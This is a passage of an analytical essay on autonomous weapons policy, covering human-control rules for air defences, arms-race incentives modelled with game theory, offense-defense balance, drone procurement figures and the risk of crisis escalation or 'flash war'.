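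Officials sometimes describe a stricter rule than the one that exists. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which discusses the previous version of the directive, notes that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy.

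The directive does require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that this phrase has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats defended its vagueness in 2016 because the right level depends on the circumstances. A ship in open water and a battery beside an airport do need different levels, but it is hard to say when a commander has broken such a flexible standard.

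The rule may be changing. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline.

A Senate committee has proposed putting firmer requirements into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft would require that operators can supervise autonomous weapons, end their engagements and return them to manual control. The weapons would have to record how they chose their targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check that the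 weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

### The case for acting first

In August 2025, Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who heads the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, argued that defences will have to identify threats, choose the right interceptor and fire without involving a person. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said. He expected drone swarms to become large enough to overwhelm current defences.

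Gainey made accurate identification a condition, although the Defense One headline reduces his position to acting first and asking later. He also considered additional sensors, intelligence and people more important than autonomy alone. His argument from numbers is sound, because automatic approval in the earlier example stopped 80 more drones than four operators could, as long as the defence had enough shots. The weak point is accurate identification, since the raid near the city shows that even 99 per cent accuracy on innocent aircraft is too low for automatic fire in crowded airspace.

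Defense One cites the Phalanx gun as proof that automatic defence is not new, but notes that a ship in open water is less likely to hit bystanders. But in February 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett hit the battleship USS Missouri with several rounds while firing at a cloud of chaff, metal strips that the Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile.

The Pentagon has since increased the pressure to act quickly. In a memo of 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Vincent (2026), who saw a copy of the memo, reports this in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The memo mainly concerns slow approvals, and delays can be deadly. But officers who must report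 every refusal have a reason to refuse less often. The Senate committee's register of failures and near misses would help to balance this by also recording the risks of acting.

### Whether people still control a fast defence

Some critics say that human supervision of a fast defence is nominal, and in the last seconds before a missile hits, they are largely right. An operator with one second left can stop the gun but has little chance of finding out whether to do so. Hawley considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

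But people can control such a defence in other ways. After the second shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force, which had authority over Patriot's engagements, forbade the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign. The order gave people real control, but it effectively took Patriot out of the fight. It did no harm only because no more ballistic missiles came.

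Others argue that people keep control by deciding in advance where, when and at what a machine may fire. Past mistakes offer mixed support for this view. Limiting the definition of anti-radiation missiles to those Iraq might have used could have saved the Tornado. A rule against automatic fire in civilian air corridors would have covered Iran Air 655, which was flying in one, but people made the decision to fire and could have overridden the rule. Limits on zones or target classes would not have saved the F/A-18 if the false track had fallen within them, because the software was searching for ballistic missiles and classified the track as one. Requiring a second radar to confirm the track might have saved the aircraft.

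Limits on automatic fire can make the raid near the city much safer for other aircraft. Suppose the commander allows automatic fire only at low-flying tracks from one direction, and this excludes 480 of the 500 other aircraft. The software would then wrongly label an average of 0.2 aircraft inside the limits as hostile, instead of five. If ten of the hundred drones fly outside the limits, an officer has to judge about 14 hostile labels, of which roughly five are wrong. At ten seconds each, this takes less than two and a half minutes. The machine handles most of the raid, and the officer checks the tracks where a mistake is most likely.

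Limiting how long automatic fire stays on also reduces mistakes. If one aircraft a minute crosses the defended area, a system left on automatic all day will wrongly mark about 14 as hostile. If the crew switch it on for only ten minutes, it will wrongly mark an average of 0.1. But they then have to notice the raid early enough to switch it on, after hours of waiting. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the Army's study of the shootdowns, described the experience as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

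An enemy can also learn the limits on automatic fire. The defence would need human approval to shoot at drones that follow an airliner's route, so an attacker who sends enough of them that way can overload the officer again. A damaged friendly aircraft may come home low, from the wrong direction and with its identification equipment broken, and so meet every condition for automatic fire.

Whoever sets the limits has to know both the software and the airspace. The Army also made its choice in advance, yet it switched on logic designed for the edge of space while the skies were full of friendly aircraft. A commander who sets limits hours before a raid at least has time to ask the air force which aircraft will be flying, and to test the rules on recorded traffic before turning on automatic fire.

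## Why rival militaries adopt the same capability

Commanders turn on automatic fire because they cannot approve every shot in time. Their governments have other reasons to want autonomous machines. Only some of these reasons would disappear if a rival held back, so they need to be considered separately.

### What pushes a military towards autonomy

The most direct pressure is the fear of being overwhelmed. As the earlier example showed, automatic approval can stop far more of a large raid than people who approve each shot. A government that expects such a raid has a reason to automate even if people pilot every attacking drone, because its crews could not keep up with the numbers. The same fear leads smaller states to buy attack drones. On 27 August 2026, Taiwan announced a US$847 million contract with the American company Anduril for 1,554 attack drones and 478 reconnaissance drones, according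 to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update* (2026). The attack drones have a range of up to 160 kilometres and could hit an invasion fleet in the middle of the Taiwan Strait or ships just off the Chinese coast.

A military may also automate to match an opponent's speed. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) quotes Robert Work, who asked in 2016, as US deputy defence secretary, how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions than people, "even if they're bad". Suppose a rocket launcher needs four minutes to stop, fire and drive away, and an enemy drone circling nearby needs one minute to reach it. The launcher escapes if the drone's operators need five minutes to get permission to strike, but the drone arrives in time if software decides at once. An army that keeps losing launchers this way will want the same software.

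Getting permission faster gives no advantage when the weapon is far from its target. A drone flying at a Shahed's speed takes half an hour to reach a launcher 90 kilometres away, so saving five minutes on permission makes no difference. The pressure for speed is therefore strongest in air defence and close to the front. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in PLA Daily consider drone warfare too fast for China's own chain of command, and that they cite Delta, the software Ukrainian units use to share a picture of the battlefield.

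Governments also copy what seems to work in other countries' wars. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that competing states imitate the most capable military among them and so come to resemble each other. T2COM (2025), the US Army's training command, believes the war in Ukraine persuaded China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) that using drones on a large scale will be critical, especially in a conflict over Taiwan. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026) describes China's effort to learn from the war as the most systematic of any outside power. Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that Hegseth also invoked "Ukraine's lesson" when he announced the command in September 2026.

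However, copying a capability that worked in one war can mislead a military preparing for a different one. Many of the drones Ukraine is known for fly over land, a few tens of kilometres from their pilots. A war over Taiwan would involve much longer flights over water, and small quadcopters would be of little use there unless they were first carried across.

A shortage of people also gives militaries a reason to adopt autonomy. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) reports that China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned company, claims one person can control a swarm of 96 of its drones. At that ratio, 100 people could control an attack by 9,600 drones, which would take 9,600 pilots if each drone needed its own. Hosford expects autonomy to let the PLA use more drones without more personnel, and perhaps with fewer. But people still have to transport, arm,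 launch and repair the drones, and the American armed services are creating new career paths for this kind of work.

Finally, some people gain from new weapons whatever the rival does. Jervis (1978) notes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states find it especially hard to cooperate when a military-industrial complex makes arms valuable for their own sake. In September 2026, Hegseth also announced Project Meridian, which is to identify the technologies the American military must master. Its directors include Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey of Anduril, the company that makes the drones Taiwan ordered. They know the technology well, but Anduril could profit from the project's conclusions. In China, Hosford describes a small firm, Xuzhou Shuotai, that advertises a target-recognition module for attack drones and is probably looking for military contracts.

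If a rival gave up its drones, the fear of being overwhelmed and the pressure for speed would ease. But a military short of soldiers would still want machines, companies would still want to sell them, and officers would still have Ukraine's example to follow.

### How a defence produces the means of attack

Automated interceptors and attack drones both have to find an object in a camera picture, recognise it and steer into it. The program that assigns interceptors to Shaheds could assign attack drones to lorries, and a factory can build both kinds of drone from similar motors, batteries and processors. Kokhanovskyy, who described the autonomous attack near Bakhmut, now also works on interceptors.

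Converting an interceptor into a ground-attack drone takes some work. An interceptor looks for its target against the sky, where there are few other objects to confuse with it. A drone that attacks ground targets has to tell an army lorry from a farmer's, and in June's Swarm Forge trial some drones wrongly proposed white pickups as targets. Most quadcopter interceptors also have a short range. A country that builds a good automated defence therefore acquires much of the guidance and manufacturing it needs for autonomous attack, but less of the target recognition.

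Defences also push the other side towards autonomy. When a defender jams the link between drone and pilot, the attacker can respond with a drone that finishes the flight on its own. When automatic guns shoot down more drones, the attacker can send more, but soon needs more pilots than it has. Both sides can end up with autonomous weapons that neither set out to build.

Militaries have begun to manage and train for drone attack and defence together. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hegseth put a single manager in charge of both offensive and defensive unmanned systems. Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2026) describes a Chinese naval exercise, shown on state television in January, in which one side attacked maritime targets with very low-flying drones and the other defended the targets.

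Jervis argues that rivals have much less to fear from each other when the weapons that protect a state are useless for attack. A fortress is the clearest example because it cannot move into a neighbour's territory. A concrete shelter or a microwave weapon fixed at an airbase is nearly as useless for attack. Mobile air defences can support an attack because they can advance with an army. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft weapons that covered the battlefield.

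Software makes it even harder to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A neighbour can see that a fortress cannot move, but nobody can tell from the outside which targets a drone will attack or whether a recent update changed them.

### Restraint as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

When weapons serve for both attack and defence, states face the security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make another feel less safe. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a railway, and Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone did. If both built one, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memo favoured building and, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility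 that neither side would build.

Suppose that states A and B each decide whether to adopt autonomous attack drones. In the tables below, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 its worst, and A's number comes first. In a prisoner's dilemma, the outcomes are:

| | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A adopts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by adopting and only 3 by holding back. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and only 1 by holding back. Adopting is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both adopt and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

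The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position. Each would rather have stag than rabbit, but a hunter who doubts the others may chase a passing rabbit.

| | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A adopts** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here both states like joint restraint best. A adopts only if it doubts that B will hold back.

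How much doubt it takes to make A build the weapon depends on how bad it would be for A to be the only one without it. If the numbers measure how good each outcome is, rather than just ranking the outcomes, A should hold back when it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If being the only one without the weapon would be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, A would have to be more than 87.5 per cent sure that B will hold back. Jervis considers this fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A state that could survive being caught without the weapon and catch up later can be more trusting.

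Inspections help in a stag hunt because they reduce each state's doubt about whether the other is holding back. They do not help in a prisoner's dilemma that the states play only once, since A would adopt the capability even if it knew that B was holding back. If the states face the same choice repeatedly, each can respond later to the other's adoption, which makes restraint possible in a prisoner's dilemma too.

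A state's reaction to learning that its rival is less well armed than it thought could show whether the two are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. If American intelligence found that China had far fewer autonomous drones than expected, the US government would slow its own programme in a stag hunt but continue it in a prisoner's dilemma. Other evidence would be whether a state offers inspections that would bind it too, and whether its officials justify the weapon in internal plans as a response to the rival's programme or by what it could achieve against a rival without one.

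Public statements fit the prisoner's dilemma better. Hegseth told troops in September that the United States needs "technological and military dominance", which two rivals cannot both have. But this is weak evidence, because a government that merely feared its rival might say the same. Pressures that don't depend on the rival, such as the shortage of soldiers, also make adoption attractive whatever the other side does.

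The answer probably depends on the weapon. A ship's automatic gun protects the crew from ordinary missiles, so a navy wants one whether or not its rival has autonomous weapons. A drone that chooses its own targets over a wide area can also endanger the side that launched it, and Scharre notes that militaries want effective control over their forces. The stag hunt is more plausible for that kind of weapon.

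Both tables are based on the assumption that the two states are better off if neither adopts autonomous machines than if both do. But a country with fewer soldiers than its enemy might prefer a war in which both sides have them. It would then have no reason to agree to joint restraint, even if it trusted its enemy completely.

### Whether larger numbers favour attack or defence

A rival's purchases are less alarming if more spending on both sides makes defence easier. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that when attacker and defender increase their investment together, in several kinds of conflict this first favours the attacker and later the defender.

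One of their models is an invasion across a front with ten points where the attacker could break through. One unit of force is the most that either side can usefully put at a single point. An attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at a point to break through there. The defender does not know where the attack will come and spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates. If both sides have equal forces, the model gives these results:

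| Units on each side | Defender's force at each point | Attacking force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With two units, the attacker sends one to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each and gets 1.2 through. With five units, the defender has enough at every point to stop even the densest attack. The pattern holds only if the number of points is limited, so that the defender can eventually cover them all, and if the defender wins wherever its coverage is complete.

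Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence works this way. They use a simple formula for the average number of missiles that hit a ship:

hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

A is the number of attacking missiles and D is the number of interceptors, which the defender divides evenly among the missiles. P is the chance that an interceptor stops its missile, and Q is the chance that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it. If P is 0.8 and Q is 1, then 100 missiles against 100 interceptors produce 20 hits, and 1,000 against 1,000 produce 200. The defence stops 80% of the missiles in both cases, but the ship takes ten times as many hits in the second. Hughes's salvo equation gives a similar result. In the earlier example, four of 24 missiles got past 20 defensive shots, and if both numbers doubled, eight would get through. A defender could avoid this increase only by filling the air around the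 ship with interceptors, which would get in each other's way.

Defending drones might do better because they can hover, coordinate their movements closely and attack several targets in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call an eventual advantage for the defence "plausible but far from certain". They wrote in 2019, when the only military swarms they knew of were not designed to carry weapons.

Ukraine's air defence offers a partial test of Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory. Between February and March 2026, Russia sent more drones but fewer got through. This looks like the theory's later phase, in which growth favours defence, but the theory concerns growth on both sides together, and Ukraine was adding defensive capacity faster than Russia was adding drones. Russia then switched to jets, and more drones got through again. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a change of technology separately from a change in numbers,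 but in Ukraine both happened within months, so the monthly totals cannot isolate the effect of numbers.

The design of the interceptors is more informative. An interceptor that rams its target can hit only one, so it behaves much like the missiles in the formula. A microwave weapon can fire repeatedly and comes closer to covering every approach, but only within a few kilometres. Defenders might therefore block every air approach to one airbase while the attacker chooses among hundreds of power stations and factories elsewhere. Growth could then favour defenders at a few valuable sites but attackers across the country as a whole.

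Drone swarms may also help attackers on land. Jensen (2026) argues in *The Art of Swarming* that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather troops for an attack, and that swarms could make offensives viable again if commanders have a clear concept for using them.

Rival states may fare worst when attackers have a moderate advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* shows this in a model of two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. When the advantage is moderate, each state needs heavy armament to deter the other, and any war is a big one. If drones give attackers an advantage of that size, both sides have a reason to keep buying them.

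### Tests, orders and deliveries

The figures that governments and companies announce describe very different stages of a programme:

| Programme | Stage | Number of drones |
|---|---|---|
| American Replicator initiative, 2023–2025 | Delivered by the deadline | Hundreds, against a goal of thousands |
| American swarm demonstration, January 2026 | Tested | 3 |
| US Army small drones, 2026–2027 | Planned | About 340,000 |
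| CETC swarm, 2026 | Claimed by the maker | 96 under one person |
| Poly Technologies drones, due by 2026 | Reported as ordered | Almost a million |
| Cloud Shadow attack drones, shown in December 2026 | Planned output | 10,000 a year |
| Russian attack drones and decoys, 2025 | Launched | 54,538 |

In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. In *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*, Robertson (2025) had doubts about the plan's prospects in January 2025. Later that year, the American press reported that deliveries were in the hundreds.

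The plans that followed are far larger. The Army's 340,000 drones are to cost $1 billion over two years, or about $2,900 each, which suggests small battlefield drones that could not cross an ocean. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Army expected tens of thousands to arrive in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. For the 2027 financial year, the Pentagon has also requested $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance initiative. Only $16.9 billion of this would buy unmanned systems. Another $14.4 billion is for defences against them, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack, and $4.5 billion for software and systems that let machines work together.

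In October, Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion more in a one-time budget bill. Oliverio reports this as a separate figure, but it is unclear from the budget request whether the two sums overlap. The Autonomous Warfare Command, which is targeted for October 2027, also depends on Congress.

Auterion's test at Camp Blanding, Florida, on 8 January 2026 was far smaller, with only three drones. It was part of Swarm Forge, and DefenseScoop reports that officials presented it as the first time an armed American swarm had attacked simulated targets. The test showed that one person can set off several real explosions with drones. The targets were inflatable tanks that could not shoot back, so it revealed little about how the drones would fare against a defence.

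China has shown larger groups. On 25 March 2026, state television broadcast a demonstration of the Atlas system, which operates a swarm from a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*). CETC's engineers say that their 96 drones can complete a mission together even without a signal. But a CETC institute cautioned in September that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, judged in April 2025 that Chinese swarm tactics were not fully developed. It thought they were more likely to appear in a near-term war than Chinese methods for combining drones with crewed weapons, according to The Washington Times (2025).

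The only source for the reported order of almost a million Chinese drones is an unnamed representative of Poly Technologies, a Chinese arms company. Defence Blog's *China places massive order for kamikaze drones* quotes the representative as saying that the firm had to turn other customers away. The order may be real, since Ukraine and Russia use small attack drones in comparable numbers. But the representative did not disclose the type of drone, and a million piloted quadcopters would be a very different force from a million autonomous ones. There is also no public evidence that the drones have arrived.

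Chengfei Integration, which manufactures the jet-powered Cloud Shadow drone, says its production lines could eventually make 100,000 of them a year. In *China’s Shahed-Like Drones Point To A Potentially Alarming New Scale*, Newdick (2026) sees no sign that China has ordered nearly that many.

Russia and Ukraine provide firmer evidence of production, because the drones they use in attacks must already have been built. Both countries now launch thousands of long-range drones a month. Totals for small battlefield drones are much higher and harder to check. President Putin said that Russia made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, and Ukraine's reported capacity is higher. People pilot most of these drones, so the totals indicate how many autonomous drones the two countries could build, not how many they have.

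### The dispute over the term "arms race"

Scharre argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race. He relied on the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, which requires two comparable rivals whose rivalry makes their military spending grow abnormally fast at the same time. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race above 10 per cent. Bloomberg Government estimated that the US military spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Scharre adds that AI is a general technology, more like electricity than a missile, so countries can compete in it without competing in weapons.

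American plans have changed a great deal since 2020. The Drone Dominance request is more than ten times the $5 billion from that year, though the two sums aren't directly comparable because much of the request would pay for aircraft, guns and supplies. The closest match is the $4.5 billion for machines that work together, which is slightly less than the 2020 figure.

Wallace's test concerns total military spending. In January 2026, President Trump called for a military budget of $1.5 trillion in 2027, up from about $1 trillion. That increase would easily pass the test if Congress provided the money. China's official military budget grew by 7.2 per cent in 2025, faster than normal but below Wallace's threshold. The Pentagon says China is still investing in AI for unmanned systems, according to DefenseScoop (2025), but the official budget leaves out some military spending and outsiders have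 no reliable total. On the published figures, at most one of the two rivals is spending at an arms-race pace. Russia and Ukraine have expanded drone production much faster, but countries at war usually buy more weapons.

Wallace also excludes growth that comes from domestic pressures. Some American spending responds to China, some to the lessons of Ukraine, and some to pressure from companies and politicians with their own interests, but nobody has worked out how much each accounts for. Spending in 2025 and 2026 therefore undermines Scharre's argument that the sums are too small, but does not yet prove his conclusion wrong.

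A test based on spending could also miss an important part of the competition. A military that already owns 100,000 piloted drones might make them autonomous by adding software and a cheap computer like the ones found at Zaporizhzhia. Scharre accepts that there could be an "arms race in speed" in the biological sense, where predator and prey both become faster and neither gains an advantage. Such a race could continue without unusual growth in military budgets.

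### Money, organisation and haste

A military under pressure to adopt a weapon may still be unable to use it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an organisation has to change to use it. One-way attack drones are cheap and need little reorganisation, which helps explain why militias in Iraq and Yemen have them. A coordinated swarm needs reliable communications, trained specialists and commanders willing to delegate. Rivals under the same pressure can therefore end up with very different forces.

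The PLA may find delegation the hardest part. Articles in PLA Daily call for decisions to be made closer to the front, but DroneXL reports that American analysts doubt the Communist Party will let officers make them. Party leaders who distrust their officers might prefer autonomous machines that follow rules set in Beijing, or they might find a machine that nobody can overrule even harder to trust.

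The American military has often been slow too. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first concept to first operational deployment. Scharre uses it to show that a slow programme can still be reckless in places, since it went into production before its first test flight. Under pressure to keep to a schedule, the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. In April 2000, that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people.

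A government that believes it is falling behind has a reason to cut testing short. Scharre advises officials not to talk of an AI arms race, because doing so may encourage rivals to take shortcuts. A government can also come to believe it is behind on little evidence, such as a manufacturer's claim about its own swarm or a salesman's remark about a million drones.

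## Whether matching autonomous forces make war more likely

A government that overestimates a rival's swarm in peacetime may waste money on too many drones. In a crisis, the same mistake could persuade it to attack. Rivals have strategic stability when neither has much incentive to strike first or to race for new weapons. One part of this is crisis stability, which means that neither has much incentive to strike first during a confrontation. Equal forces do not guarantee crisis stability, because two equally armed states can both be in danger if whoever attacks first gains a large advantage.

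### The fear of being struck first

The American economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational rivals could reason their way into a war neither wanted. The book version, Schelling (1980), opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot for fear that the householder is about to. The householder can guess this and so has a reason to shoot first.

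A simple threshold shows how weapons affect this fear. Suppose that peace costs a state nothing, striking first costs it F, and being struck first costs it S. If the state puts the chance of an attack at *q*, waiting costs it *q* × S on average. Striking is cheaper when:

*q* > F ÷ S

If S is 100 and F is 60, the state strikes only if it thinks an attack is more than 60 per cent likely. Suppose it buys weapons that would destroy more of the enemy's force in the first blow, so that F falls to 30 and the threshold to 30 per cent. A state that thinks an attack is 40 per cent likely would wait without these weapons but strike with them, even though its rival has done nothing new. If the rival buys the same weapons, S rises and the threshold falls further.

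The model omits several things that usually make striking less attractive. One is that both sides may strike at once. If the state would lose 65 in that case, the threshold with F at 30 rises from 30 to 46 per cent, because striking no longer limits the loss to 30 when the enemy is also attacking. The model also allows only two choices, to strike or to do nothing. A state that thinks an attack 40 per cent likely could scatter its aircraft instead. If scattering them adds a loss of 5 but halves the damage from an attack, the state loses 25 on average, compared with 30 for striking and 40 for doing nothing.

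Another omission is that *q* depends on what the rival believes. Schelling expected each side's fear to increase the other's, but found that this does not happen between calculating players. In the book's example, each side has some known chance of attacking without good reason, through madness, error or accident. If that chance is 20 per cent on each side, both hold back, and if it is 80 per cent, both attack. Repeated guessing about what the other side thinks does not change the outcome in either case.

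The spiral returns when people act out of fear or rely on a faulty warning system. A warning system can report a seagull as a bomber or miss a real bomber, and reducing one error usually increases the other. A state that fears attack will accept weaker evidence of one, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same. Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 2 per cent plus half the other side's chance. Both then settle at 4 per cent. If the fraction is nine tenths instead of half, both settle at 20 per cent.

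Autonomous weapons have a setting of this kind in their software, which determines how much evidence a machine needs before it fires. A rival cannot see the setting, so it has to guess. Schelling also showed that a state can gain by making itself visibly unable to launch a surprise attack. That is hard to do with a weapon whose behaviour depends on hidden code.

Pre-emptive wars seem to be rare. The political scientist Dan Reiter found only three in about a century, according to an article from the Carnegie Council: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. The low count is reassuring, but the First World War killed millions of people.

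Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* points out that an advantage from attacking first can make peace harder to negotiate even when it is too small to cause a pre-emptive war. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each of them 10. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would accept any division that gives each at least 40. If attacking first raises the chance of winning by five percentage points, each will want at least 45. If it raises the chance by more than ten points, no division satisfies both.

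### Speed, surprise and interacting algorithms

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that autonomous weapons would make crises more dangerous through both accidents and deliberate action. To illustrate an accident, they imagine two rivals' swarms close together when both governments think war could break out. Waiting for a person to judge an apparent attack could mean losing the swarm, so the designers let the software evade or shoot back within a split second. The software could then mistake sunlight glinting on metal for a rocket flame and start an exchange of fire.

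Neither military could test this encounter beforehand, because neither has the other's software. Programs can also produce an absurd result together even when each follows its own rule correctly. Altmann and Sauer recall that in April 2011 two sellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. If one program sets its price 1 per cent below its competitor's, and the other sets its price 27 per cent above, each round of repricing raises both prices by about 26 per cent. A $100 book would then cost nearly $1 million after 40 rounds.

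During the Cold War, people had time to catch such errors. Both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, including one caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds. Ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, so officers could check a second source.

Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous weapons make a deliberate surprise attack more tempting by combining three features. Uncrewed weapons put no pilots at risk, small drones can be cheap enough to throw away, and a swarm that arrives from many directions is hard to stop. None of these features is new on its own. In the threshold model, the greater temptation means a lower F.

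Both arguments apply mainly to rivals with similar weapons. Altmann and Sauer accept that the spiral would not occur against an enemy without autonomous weapons, so the second side's purchase can create a danger that the first side's did not. The accident also requires governments to let their machines attack as well as defend. Automatic air defences have shot down friendly aircraft without starting a war between rivals, but they are built to fire at incoming weapons. A machine that also fired at the launcher would be attacking the enemy's ships or territory, and the enemy's machines might do the same.

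Horowitz analyses the problem through two features of autonomous weapons, greater speed and reduced human control, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk on research published in 2019. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his point that fighting at machine speed can bring victory or defeat sooner. A leader who expects to win within hours by striking first, and to lose within hours by waiting, sees a low F and a high S. Speed can therefore lower the threshold even if the weapons do no more damage than older ones.

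Reduced human control could make war more or less likely. A machine may attack when its government does not want it to. But a machine that will certainly retaliate can also make a threat more believable, because the enemy cannot hope that the machine's owner will back down. Schelling described a related tactic, in which a threat works because the side making it does not fully control what happens next. However, the arrangement deters only if the enemy can see it, and the enemy cannot see the machine's software.

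The pressure to match a rival's speed could also grow during a crisis. A navy might at first require a person to approve each shot, then drop that rule when it learns that its rival has dropped the same requirement.

### Whether there could be a flash war

Scharre, a former Pentagon official, gives the fear of runaway machines its best-known name, "flash war". CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) compares a possible flash war to a flash crash, in which trading programs send share prices tumbling within minutes. Regulators can suspend trading when prices move too fast, but a battle has no such circuit breaker. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Scharre adds that a commander can tell people to defend themselves but not to start a war. He says people can work out roughly what this means, but a machine may not understand the consequences in the same way.

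The comparison is with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share indices fell by about 5 per cent in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Automated trading played a large part in the fall. A five-second pause in trading of one important futures contract helped stop it, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

Trading programs resemble rival swarms in that they belong to competitors who hide their methods, they react to each other faster than people can follow, and nobody can rehearse all their interactions. War would be worse in some respects, because rival states have no common authority that can stop both sides at once, and a ship's sinking can't be undone the way a trade can be cancelled. Each military could program its own machines to stop after the first exchange, but a side that stops alone may lose the rest of its force.

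But trades take effect almost instantly, while weapons have to travel:

| Movement | Distance | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones flying at each other | 500 metres | 360 km/h combined | 5 seconds |
| Missile between warships | 20 km | 1,000 km/h | 72 seconds |
| Reinforcements flying at a Shahed's speed | 100 km | 180 km/h | 33 minutes |

A trading program can also buy and sell the same share thousands of times, whereas a one-way attack drone can attack only once. Suppose two groups of 50 drones meet over the sea and destroy each other within a minute. If the next wave must come from bases 100 kilometres away, the two governments have half an hour to find out what happened and call it off. That is very little time for a cabinet to act, but about as long as the longest missile warnings of the Cold War.

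A flash skirmish between machines that are already close together is therefore plausible. A flash war would also require governments to let software launch the next wave and choose targets farther away. Cyberattacks and jamming are more like stock trading, because they need almost no travel time and the attacker can repeat them. Altmann and Sauer quote Work, the deputy defence secretary, as saying in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines in these fields.

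### Why machines might restrain a crisis

Leaders can keep the decision to go to war separate from permission to fire in self-defence. For example, a government could allow a ship to shoot down any missile that approaches it, but require government approval for any attack on the enemy's coast. The two are easiest to separate when the machine can only defend. This becomes harder when a ship waiting for permission would lose its chance to hit the launcher before the launcher fires again.

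Strong defences may also deter an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. If automated interceptors cut S, the damage from being struck first, from 100 to 50 while F stays at 30, the threshold rises from 30 to 60 per cent. But a defence also protects a state that attacks first. The enemy can then reply only with whatever survived, and the interceptors may stop nearly all of it, as in the earlier example of two fleets. If the defence also cuts F from 30 to 5, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences during the Cold War for similar reasons.

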